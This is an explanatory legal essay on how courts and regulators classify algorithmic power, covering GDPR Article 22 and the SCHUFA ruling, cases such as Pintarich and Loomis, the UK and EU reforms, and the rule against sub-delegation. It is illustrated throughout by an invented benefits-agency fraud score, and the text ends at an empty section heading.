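# The legal status of algorithmic power, and how it can outgrow its mandate and its human controllers

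## What algorithmic power is and why its legal class matters

Algorithmic power is the capacity to change people's options or legal position through the outputs of an algorithm, whoever holds it. A welfare office holds it when a computer score guides its fraud investigations. So do banks that grade borrowers by software, delivery platforms that assign and withdraw work automatically, and social media companies that rank what their users see. Organizations often gain this power by adopting software, without a statute that explicitly grants it. Courts and regulators then have to fit it into an existing legal class: a decision, a delegation, a rule, private power, or the act of someone who is responsible for it. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) treat AI governance as a constitutional problem about authority that technical regulation cannot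 settle.

### Basic terms

徐 (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, a study of automated investment advice, defines an algorithm as a series of instructions that tell a computer what to do. Lucero, in *美国算法治理政策与实施进路*, a survey of American policy, defines it more narrowly as a digital process or rule that designers embed in software to complete a task, and that humans do not carry out entirely themselves. The narrower definition is more useful to lawyers because it draws attention to the part of the task that humans no longer do.

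A rule-based system applies "if this, then that" conditions that people wrote in advance. A learning system derives a model from past examples, called training data, and uses it to make predictions about new cases. An AI agent works towards a goal over several steps and operates other software along the way. The difference between rules and learning matters for responsibility. Somebody wrote each condition in a rule-based system and can, at least in principle, explain it. In a learning system, people choose the data and the target, but nobody writes the resulting pattern. *算法权力在管理领域的研究回顾、探索与展望* (包, 马 and colleagues, 2024), a review of management research, notes that some learning systems continue to revise themselves without human intervention.

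An invented example helps define the remaining terms. A benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and buys a system from a software company that gives each claim a fraud score. The system flags the 2 per cent of claims with the highest scores, and caseworkers review them.

The software company is the developer because it builds the system, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the system on people. The agency is also the controller because it decides what the score is for and can change or stop it. (Data-protection law defines "controller" more specifically, as the body that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data.) The score's mandate is the set of tasks, purposes and limits laid down by the statute, contract or internal order that authorised it. Formally, the score is decision support, meaning that a human is supposed to weigh it before deciding. If the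 agency refused claims on the score alone, it would be making automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

### Influence, practical power and legal authority

Writers on algorithmic power often conflate influence over behaviour, the practical power to settle an outcome, and legal authority. An app that nudges its users into sharing more data than they intended has influence over them, but they can still refuse. A system has practical power when refusing no longer helps. *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* (周 and 黄, 2026), an article on digital power's place between the public and private spheres, describes a housing compound where a face-recognition system restricts the entry of owners who are behind on their management fees. The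 system shuts them out without anyone issuing an order or serving a document.

Legal authority, by contrast, is the ability to change a person's rights or duties by a valid act. The gate may work perfectly and the exclusion may still be unlawful, if no one had the right to exclude that owner. An agency may also have full authority to refuse a claim and never use it. *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law* (Sun and Xiao, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It treats digital power, its wider term for power that rests on digital technology, as a concept of the social sciences and not a statutory power, even though digital power already shows features that lawyers associate with power, such as coercion and exclusivity.

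In the benefits agency, the score influences caseworkers. It may also determine outcomes, depending on how they respond to the flags. Either way, the agency keeps the legal authority to refuse a claim.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives the most usable account of the practical side of algorithmic power. He treats power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Computational systems increase this power in three respects: degree (how much difference it makes to a person), scope (how wide a range of choices it reaches) and concentration (how few people hold it over how many).

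Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending and informs decisions on pretrial detention in the United States. Previously, people could affect bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to favor one understanding of fairness over another. Concentration can also make up for a low degree of power over each person. Promoting or burying one person's post matters little, but making the same choice across a whole platform can shape public debate.

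Scope, degree and concentration should be assessed separately. The fraud score is narrow in scope because it concerns one kind of claim, but its degree may be high for a family that lives on the benefit. Its concentration is also high, because one cut-off applies to every claimant.

The "one-way" condition is probably too strict if taken literally. 包 and colleagues report research on food couriers who kept refusing orders from restaurants with a poor reputation until the algorithm raised the delivery fee. The couriers had some control over the platform, though far less than it had over them. Lazar allows that others may reject the condition and thinks this would change little in his argument.

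He also does not think power is bad in itself, since it can protect the weak or serve social justice. But he argues that good results do not make power legitimate, especially when someone uses it to govern. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Public agencies and social media companies both do this, and we can ask who gave them the right to.

### Where the notion comes from

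In English-language scholarship, the idea of algorithmic power grew out of work on code as regulation. Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, made the phrase "code is law" famous. 郝 (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, a study of the risks of algorithmic administration, recalls that Lessig credited the phrase to Joel Reidenberg and asked who writes the code and on what values. 周 and 黄 read the phrase largely as a metaphor. Code regulates conduct online as legal rules do elsewhere, by making some actions possible and others impossible, but that does not make it law.

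The Chinese literature on *suanfa quanli* (算法权力), or algorithmic power, centres on its legal nature. According to Sun and Xiao, Chinese researchers were discussing digital technology and power by the late 1990s, at first in connection with digital television, but legal scholars turned to algorithmic power only in 2018. Since then, more than 50 articles on it have appeared in CNKI, a large Chinese academic database. Calling it a power is already a legal claim in this literature, because on the traditional view, which Sun and Xiao also report, only the state has power in law, while private parties have rights. Whether a platform's dominance should still bring public-law duties is a separate dispute.

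One recurring worry in these writings is that algorithmic power expands out of sight. 周 and 黄 argue that physical space once helped to limit state authority, which was supposed to stop at the door of the home. In a digital system, they say, the boundary is a set of access permissions that somebody can widen or narrow at any time and that the system then enforces automatically. 张 and 孙 (2021), in *算法权力及其国家能力形塑的主体透视*, argue that the state's algorithmic power tends to expand, and 陈 (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制*, finds that platforms use theirs to encroach on public power. Implicit expansion is growth in what an algorithm in effect decides, without a new legal grant of authority. It differs from drift, which is a widening gap between what a system does and what its controllers intend or know.

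The other worry is *yihua* (异化), usually translated as "alienation", in which something people made turns against those it should serve. The word appears in the titles of several legal articles that 郝 cites. *解蔽数智时代的算法权力及其抽象统治* gives a sweeping philosophical version, in which algorithmic power is subject to the power of capital and people believe they choose freely while outside forces direct them. It is hard to see how a court could apply that. 田 (2022), in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, gives the idea a more workable form in labour law. In 田's account, the employer's algorithmic power is a technical extension of the ordinary right to manage labour, and the machine turns a direct conflict between employer and worker into an indirect one between worker and machine. From this 田 derives limits, at least some of which a tribunal could apply: employers should explain the system to workers, and the algorithm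 should not discriminate, directly decide matters of major interest to a worker or undermine solidarity among workers.

### A power, or the carrier of one

Chinese scholars disagree about whether an algorithm is a power, and 郝 sorts them into three positions. Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun hold that algorithms are power because they dominate behaviour. Yu Miao equates algorithmic power with the power of platforms. Tou Xiaodong and Ouyang Enqian deny that an algorithm is a power, because people carry out whatever coercion it seems to exert.

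郝 criticizes the first two. If the algorithm is the power, it is unclear whether the law should regulate the algorithm, the power or some combination of both. If algorithmic power is only platform power, the government's own use of algorithms is left out. 郝 would rather regulate all the relations among the public power of government, the private power of platforms and the rights of individuals.

English-language management research contains much the same split, as 包 and colleagues show. Neyland and Möllers regard the algorithm as a designed instrument of control, made of if-then rules, with no power of its own. Lundahl, and Wood and colleagues, answer that ratings and rankings form a structure of power, because platform workers get paid only if they follow the instructions. Both camps accept that algorithms affect behaviour, so they disagree partly about the word "power". Their substantive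 disagreement is over how far the people behind a system still determine its results.

周 and 黄 take the boldest position. They argue that technology no longer merely strengthens a government or a company but itself holds power, as an "intermediate power" between public and private. One of their examples is the ranking of trending topics, which brings some issues to public attention and leaves others out. Another is the housing compound, where they say the technical system holds the power, rather than the state or the property manager. The compound is a weak example, because someone must have connected the gate to the record of unpaid fees, and presumably someone can remove a name from that record. Their argument is stronger for learning systems, whose designers may be unable to explain a particular result. But people who can't predict a system's output may still be able to switch it off.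 周 and 黄 also concede that "intermediate power" is a descriptive concept that does not yet bear directly on anyone's rights and duties.

For legal purposes, the carrier view is therefore the better starting point at present, because it leads to a person or body that a court can give orders to. But 郝 notes that when a system behaves with considerable autonomy, blaming its user or designer can look unfair, and blaming the algorithm looks impossible.

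### What hangs on the classification

The legal class of an algorithmic system first affects what authorisation its use requires. A public body, unlike a private person, may do only what the law empowers it to do. If the fraud score is an office tool, the benefits agency may need little more than its ordinary power to buy software. But if the score in effect exercises the agency's power to refuse claims, the arrangement begins to look like delegation, in which the body that holds a legal power lets another exercise it, and the agency must find a legal basis for it. 郝 similarly argues that replacing government decisions with algorithmic ones conflicts with the Chinese constitution and the organic law on local government, which assign executive functions to the governments themselves.

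The legal class of algorithmic power also affects procedure. Chen Jinghui, whom Sun and Xiao quote, argues that once lawyers recognise algorithmic power, they should treat algorithms as a matter of due process rather than as speech or trade secrets. A court could then ask whether the affected person received notice, reasons and a hearing, without having to open the software's "black box". Sun and Xiao consider this feasible but too narrow. Engineers can make a surveillance algorithm accurate and transparent, but they cannot decide which street corner the police should watch, and a fair procedure does not settle whether the authorities should use the algorithm there at all.

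In the United States, some algorithms may still be classified as speech. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* reports that courts have not decided whether or how the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, applies to algorithms that select and generate content. Two of the school's professors, Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam, argue that it does cover them. If they are right, a legislature that wants to regulate such an algorithm would have to address a constitutional objection that is unlikely to apply to a fraud score, which expresses nothing to the public.

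Procedural problems can remain even after the legal class of algorithmic power is settled. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated processing if it has a major effect on them. 郝 asks whether this right covers an automated fine. If the citizen cannot refuse the fine, it may be unlawful. If the citizen can refuse it and an official then imposes a different fine, the second fine may break the rule against fining the same act twice.

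Whom a claimant can sue depends on attribution, the legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular person or body. 郝 would keep the government as the only administrative party and hold the supplier answerable under its agreement with the government. A claimant who loses a benefit would sue the agency, and the agency would then pursue the software company. 陈 describes a platform's algorithm as the platform's "agent" and directs the remedies at the platform.

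Finally, classification determines how much a court can examine. A judge who regards the fraud score as an aid will examine the caseworker's decision on one claim and the reasons for it, and may never consider the 2 per cent cut-off, whereas a judge who regards the cut-off as a rule can ask whether the agency was entitled to adopt it. 郝 mentions a Chinese locality that revoked more than 1,000 traffic violations because a fault in the camera system had produced them. If each violation had counted only as a separate decision, every driver would have had to contest their own, and those who did not know of the fault would probably have paid.

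## When an algorithm's output counts as a decision

If a benefits agency's caseworkers refuse nearly every claim that its software flags, a claimant may reasonably believe that the software made the decision, while the agency will say that a caseworker did. In the European Union the claimant has a fair chance of winning, because the EU's highest court has held that a score can itself be a decision. In similar disputes, courts in Australia and Wisconsin have instead asked what the official or judge actually considered.

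### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main statute on personal data, gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) sets out the three conditions that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) finds in the article. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must produce legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's reliability, health or performance at work.

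Refusing a benefit produces a legal effect because it settles what the state has to pay. Refusing a loan usually does not, since nobody has a right to a loan, but it can disrupt someone's life enough to count as similarly significant. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

When all three conditions hold, an organization may take the decision only under one of three exceptions:

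- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so an organization can break it even if no one has objected.

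Two of the exceptions are of little use to the benefits agency. It has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs the money to pay rent can hardly consent freely. If its score counts as an automated decision, the agency will need a law that authorises such decisions.

The agency's natural defence is that a caseworker signs off every refusal. According to Noguera, until 2023 companies generally understood Article 22 not to apply if a human took the last step, however heavily that human relied on a score.

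### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness and sells the ratings to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) and described its method in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

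The score gives SCHUFA's last point some support. If 85.96 per cent is read as the chance of repayment, about one in seven comparable borrowers would fail to repay. Some lenders might accept that risk at a higher interest rate and others would not, so the score leads to a refusal only once a lender has set a cut-off.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018 and lost. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing such a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that it is.

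The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly. In their view, it covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change the person's legal position, and it can include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling. On the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role", and producing it was a decision in its own right.

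In his Verfassungsblog commentary, Nathan Genicot remarks that the Court seems to have swapped the first and third conditions. It treated whether the score determines the outcome for the consumer as a question about the score's effects, although it seems to be a question about whether the score is a decision. In practice, the word "decision" therefore adds little to the test, which depends on how closely the lender follows the score.

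The CJEU also argued that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If scoring were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would have made no decision. The bank might owe it but generally could not provide it, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. This argument is strong when one firm sells scores to another. It is weaker for the benefits agency, which runs the fraud score itself and can be expected to find out how it works, although a supplier that guards its trade secrets could put the agency in much the same position as the bank.

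Under the judgment, credit scoring of this kind is lawful only if one of the three exceptions applies. Germany has a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient authorisation, partly because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

Under the judgment, the status of the benefits agency's score depends on how caseworkers handle the 2,000 claims that the system flags each year. If they refuse 1,900 of them, the agency resembles the bank in SCHUFA. If they refuse 300, the score probably does not play a determining role. Between those figures the position is uncertain, because the CJEU set no minimum percentage and used "almost all" only to describe the facts of the case. A high refusal rate also does not prove that caseworkers defer to the score, since an accurate score would lead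 to many refusals even if they examined each file with an open mind. A better test would be how often caseworkers clear a flagged claim when the documents in the file contradict the flag.

### One score, several buyers

Genicot welcomes the judgment but objects that whether SCHUFA has made a decision appears to depend on what its customer does afterwards. If one bank rejects everyone below a threshold and another treats the score as one factor among many, the same score counts as a decision only at the first bank. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score, yet the GDPR obliges it to tell people about automated decision-making when it obtains their data, before any bank has seen the score. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores, and each may give them a different weight.

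Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision as one possible solution. He points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the key factors that lowered it, whatever the score is later used for. This approach would be easier to administer, but the American duty only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 also contains a prohibition. If every score were a decision, a credit agency would need consent or a statute even for a score that lenders barely look at. It would probably make more sense to extend the duty to explain to all scores and keep the prohibition for those that determine the outcome, though that would require legislation.

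The objection also applies, in a milder form, within a single organization. Caseworkers in one office of the benefits agency may follow the flags while those in another investigate properly. On the CJEU's reasoning, only claimants in the first office could be subject to an automated decision, even though the agency bought one system and gave both offices the same instructions.

### Enforcement since 2025

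The Austrian Data Protection Authority applied the SCHUFA reasoning in a case decided on 25 September 2025. According to PPC Land, the case began with a complaint in August 2024. A man had applied online for an electricity contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. According to datenschutz notizen, the supplier confirmed his application and then rejected it within about a minute, based on a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection.

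The refusal thus involved two automated decisions, which the authority treated differently. KSV1870's score counted as a decision because the supplier relied on it as a decisive criterion. No exception covered the score, since KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no statute authorised the scoring and he had not consented. The supplier's automatic refusal was also a decision, but the authority accepted that it was necessary for entering into a contract. The authority reprimanded both companies for poor transparency.

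The result is odd because the supplier may lawfully automate an answer that depends on a score the credit agency may not lawfully produce. The contract exception leaves some room for argument, because it refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller" without stating that this must be the controller that made the decision. noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025), published by the privacy group that represented the complainant, reports that the authority banned KSV1870 from running further automated credit checks on him without his consent. The ban protects only him and was not final when noyb announced it, and noyb expected an appeal.

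A few days later, the data protection commissioner in Hamburg announced a fine of EUR 492,000 against a financial company that had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit records. The commissioner's own announcement, the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), says the company was fined because it did not adequately explain the rejections when the customers asked about them. The fine was not for the automation itself, though it has sometimes been cited as evidence that regulators are turning against automated refusals. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it.

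In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber, of EUR 824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

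Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate the fare. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension and, according to the Dutch authority, to permanent removal from the platform. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) treats these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in making them. These decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

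Uber disputes the central fact, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies provide for human review and let drivers challenge a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes fraud suspensions and other years. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling.

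The Uber case is legally simpler than SCHUFA because the company that ran the system also blocked the accounts. If the Dutch authority is right about the facts, the case easily meets the three conditions. A right to challenge a suspension afterwards does not change this. Article 22 requires an opportunity for human intervention as a safeguard for automated decisions that fall under an exception. That requirement would make no sense if later review turned the original decision into a human one.

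The case also matters for agencies that withhold payments while they investigate. Suppose the fraud system stops a claimant's benefit as soon as it flags the claim, and a caseworker reviews the file three weeks later. The caseworker may well make a genuine decision about the claim. But the software alone stopped the benefit, and three weeks without income is at least as serious for a family on benefits as a suspension is for a driver.

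### Australia: no decision without a mental process

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) points in the opposite direction. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. After conversations with an official about the request, Pintarich received a letter in December 2014 in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as "inclusive of" estimated interest. He paid the lump sum on time.

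The tax office then said it had never agreed to cancel the interest. The official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system had generated the text and sent it from another location. He had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain the sentence about interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. In 2016 the office made what it regarded as its first decision on the request, and cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel interest in 2014 and could not use it again.

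All three judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but two ruled against him. They adopted an earlier judge's view that a decision generally involves someone reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, explains that the majority found an outward act, the letter, but no mental process by which anyone had reached a conclusion.

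Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions generally involve thought, but not that they always do. People sometimes decide without explicit mental engagement, or decide something they did not intend. Courts have a "slip rule" for correcting accidental errors in their own decisions, which presupposes that a slip can be part of a decision. He also observed that a complex decision without any human mental process had once been inconceivable, and doubted that the traditional account suited automated systems. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports another point from his dissent, that the majority's approach let the tax office disown the part of the letter that cancelled the interest while holding Pintarich to the payment arrangement in the same letter.

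Kerr's argument was stronger on fairness, since Pintarich had no way of knowing what the official had or had not thought. But the High Court did not take up the case, so the majority's ruling stands. A later court could confine the ruling to clerical accidents, because the computer in *Pintarich* filled in a form letter without evaluating anything, and the letter did not state the conclusion the official had in mind. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review.

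If a court did apply the majority's test in *Pintarich* to software that decides by itself, it could find that there was no decision at all, whereas Article 22 imposes stricter rules on a process because no human thought is involved. If a benefits system sent out refusals with no caseworker involved, a European claimant could object that the agency had broken a prohibition. An Australian claimant might first have to persuade the court that there was something to review, although she could use the same reasoning to argue that the agency had still not decided her claim. The agency could also disown a letter that granted a benefit by mistake by saying, as the tax office did, that nobody had meant it. If a caseworker spent ten seconds on a flagged claim before refusing it, that would probably satisfy the test, which requires a mental process but sets no standard for its quality.

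### Wisconsin: one factor among several

The best-known case in the United States concerns COMPAS, the risk assessment tool that is Lazar's example of concentrated power. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and attempting to flee an officer. The sentencing judge had a COMPAS assessment of his risk of reoffending, and Loomis argued that its use violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley.

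The court assumed that the judge makes the decision, and asked how much weight the judge may give the score. It did not ask whether the score was itself a decision. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, a judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. A judge may use it as one factor in diverting offenders from prison to an alternative, in assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and in setting the terms of probation.

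These uses are hard to keep apart. If a judge concludes, partly from the score, that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community, the alternative is usually prison. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, who says that, other things being equal, a high risk score will make a minimum sentence or a sentence without prison much less likely, whatever instructions the judge receives.

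Loomis lost because the sentencing judge had given reasons besides the COMPAS score. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement from COMPAS's maker, equivant, explains that the score was not determinative because the judge had said that independent factors supported it. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since a sentencing judge can nearly always cite something else in the file. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion but wrote separately, would have required judges to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool on the record, including its strengths and weaknesses.

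The CJEU and the Wisconsin court both ask whether a score determines the outcome. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks generally respond to low scores, while the Wisconsin court relied on one judge's stated reasons in one case. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers refuse 1,900 of 2,000 flagged claims, and every refusal letter mentions a missing payslip or an inconsistent address as well as the flag. A court that followed *Loomis* and read the letters one at a time might find nothing wrong. Under *SCHUFA*, the court would also consider how often caseworkers refuse flagged claims. *Loomis* is a ruling on criminal sentencing in one American state, so it would not bind a court in a benefits case, but its method resembles how judges ordinarily review individual decisions.

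### New statutory tests

Legislators have begun to redefine when an algorithm's output counts as a decision. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A caseworker's signature alone is therefore not enough to count as meaningful involvement, although it is harder to say what makes review meaningful in practice.

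The new articles set a stricter test for human involvement than the old one did, but they allow more decisions to be made without it. Article 22B keeps a general ban only for significant decisions that rest wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as health data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for certain decisions in the substantial public interest. Under Article 22C, organizations may automate most other significant decisions if they inform people about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to settle the question that OQ spent five years litigating.

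Whether the benefits agency could automate refusals would then depend heavily on the type of benefit. A fraud score for a disability benefit almost certainly draws on health data and would fall under the ban unless an exception applied. A score for a housing benefit might use only income, rent and address, in which case the agency could automate refusals as long as it offered the safeguards. British courts are also free to depart from the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the United Kingdom left the EU. Article 22A refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision", and it is unclear whether a British court would treat the score or the refusal that follows as the decision.

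Under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, developers' duties also depend partly on how much a system influences decisions. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as judging creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and normally classes systems built for them as high-risk. This classification brings duties on matters such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or carry out a preparatory task.

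A developer has to make this assessment before it puts the system on the market, so it judges the system by its intended use. This avoids the problem Genicot raises, that a score's legal character changes with each buyer, but a developer can sincerely describe its product as preparatory and then sell it to an agency whose overworked caseworkers follow it every time. The Act deals with part of this problem by excluding from the exemption any listed system that profiles people. The fraud score is almost certainly profiling, because it evaluates the reliability of individual claimants from their personal data. If it falls within the listed use for public benefits, as seems likely, its supplier could not avoid the high-risk class by calling it decision support. A program that only sorted incoming claims by date or checked that each form was complete would probably qualify for the exemption.

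The European Commission has also proposed to rewrite Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws presented in November 2025, would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the same decision. This would settle a long-running argument over what "necessary" means. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change.

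Banks and energy suppliers would gain the most from it, because they could automate refusals without having to show that human staff could not do the job. It is less clear whether credit agencies such as KSV1870 would gain, since the Austrian authority rejected the contract exception on the ground that the agency had no contract with the applicant. The benefits agency would gain almost nothing, because it deals with claimants under statute and would still need a law that allows software to refuse them.

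## When a public decision-maker may let an algorithm decide

An agency that complies with data-protection law may still have no power to let software decide. Legislatures give powers to particular offices, such as a minister, a board or the head of an agency, and an act is generally invalid if someone else exercised the power. If the benefits agency's software refuses a claim, the claimant can therefore object that Parliament told the agency to decide it and the agency did not.

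### The rule against sub-delegation

Under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again, because the legislature has already chosen who should exercise it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the local dock labour board had the power to discipline London dockers but left suspensions to a port manager. The English Court of Appeal applied the rule and held that the manager's suspensions were void.

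The rule against delegation is a presumption about what the legislature intended, and it has exceptions. According to an article on Mondaq, Canadian courts apply it only to powers that involve significant discretion or independent judgment, so an official may delegate purely administrative work. To delegate other powers, the official needs express or implied statutory authority. Even then, the delegation must be "proper", which means that standards, rules and conditions must limit what the delegate can decide.

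In the benefits agency, software that checks whether a claimant's income exceeds a fixed sum probably falls outside the rule, because the check involves almost no judgment. A power to refuse people who have not taken "reasonable steps" to find work requires judgment. To delegate that power, the agency must set standards, which is difficult with a learning system. The agency can tell a human delegate which factors matter and how much, but nobody writes the pattern that a learning system follows, so a court may doubt that the agency has set any standards.

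*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) draws on a comparable requirement in American constitutional law, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Caputo suggests that such guidance could make it reasonable to delegate some technical tasks to AI systems, perhaps with an accountable human keeping the final say.

### The argument against machine decisions

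Applied to algorithms, the rule gives an argument with three premises:

1. The statute gives the discretion to a named office.
2. That office may let another exercise the discretion only with express or implied authority.
3. An official who adopts an algorithm's output without independent judgment has let the algorithm exercise the discretion.

If all three hold and the office has no such authority, the act is invalid. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

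The objection to insisting on the "named office" is that ministers hardly ever personally take the decisions that statutes assign to them. In the leading English case, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an official had requisitioned a food company's factory during the Second World War under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The company complained that the Commissioners had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all, so responsible officials normally act for them, and constitutionally an official's decision is the minister's own. On this view the official is not a delegate, so the rule against sub-delegation does not apply.

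*Carltona* only establishes that an official's judgment counts as the minister's decision, so it offers little help when no official has exercised any judgment. There are still two arguments for extending it to software. The practical need is the same when an agency has 100,000 claims to process. A minister could also answer to Parliament for bad software, just as Lord Greene said a minister would have to answer for giving important work to an official too junior to do it competently.

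The principle also applies mainly to ministers and their departments, so a local council or an independent board generally has to find its authority in its own statute. Even for ministers, it does not cover every power. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the law required the Secretary of State to consider his detention order personally and a junior minister had made it instead.

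### Statutes that let a computer decide

Some legislatures have expressly authorised automated decisions. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's social security decisions, as long as one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for the computer's operation. In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Secretary's control. The law then treats the program's decision as the Secretary's.

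Where such a clause applies, the argument from sub-delegation fails because Parliament has expressly given the authority. The Australian version also removes the difficulty in *Pintarich*, where the tax office was not bound by its own letter because no official had reached a conclusion through a mental process. Under section 6A, there is a decision even if no official considered the matter.

If ministers could already decide by computer under *Carltona*, Parliament would hardly have needed section 2, which suggests that agencies whose statutes have no such clause lack the power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since drafters often write down powers that probably exist anyway, to avoid later disputes.

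The clauses leave open who must consider the claim. An officer can be "responsible" for a computer's operation by keeping it running, without knowing anything about the people whose claims it refuses. Parliament passed the British clause in 1998, when a benefits computer mostly applied rules that people had written, but the wording would also cover a learning system. When a clause makes the decision the Secretary's own, the Secretary is also answerable for its faults. If the statute requires the Secretary to consider a claimant's health and the program never receives that information, the claimant can challenge the refusal as she could if an official had ignored her medical certificate.

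### Whether a tool can be a delegate

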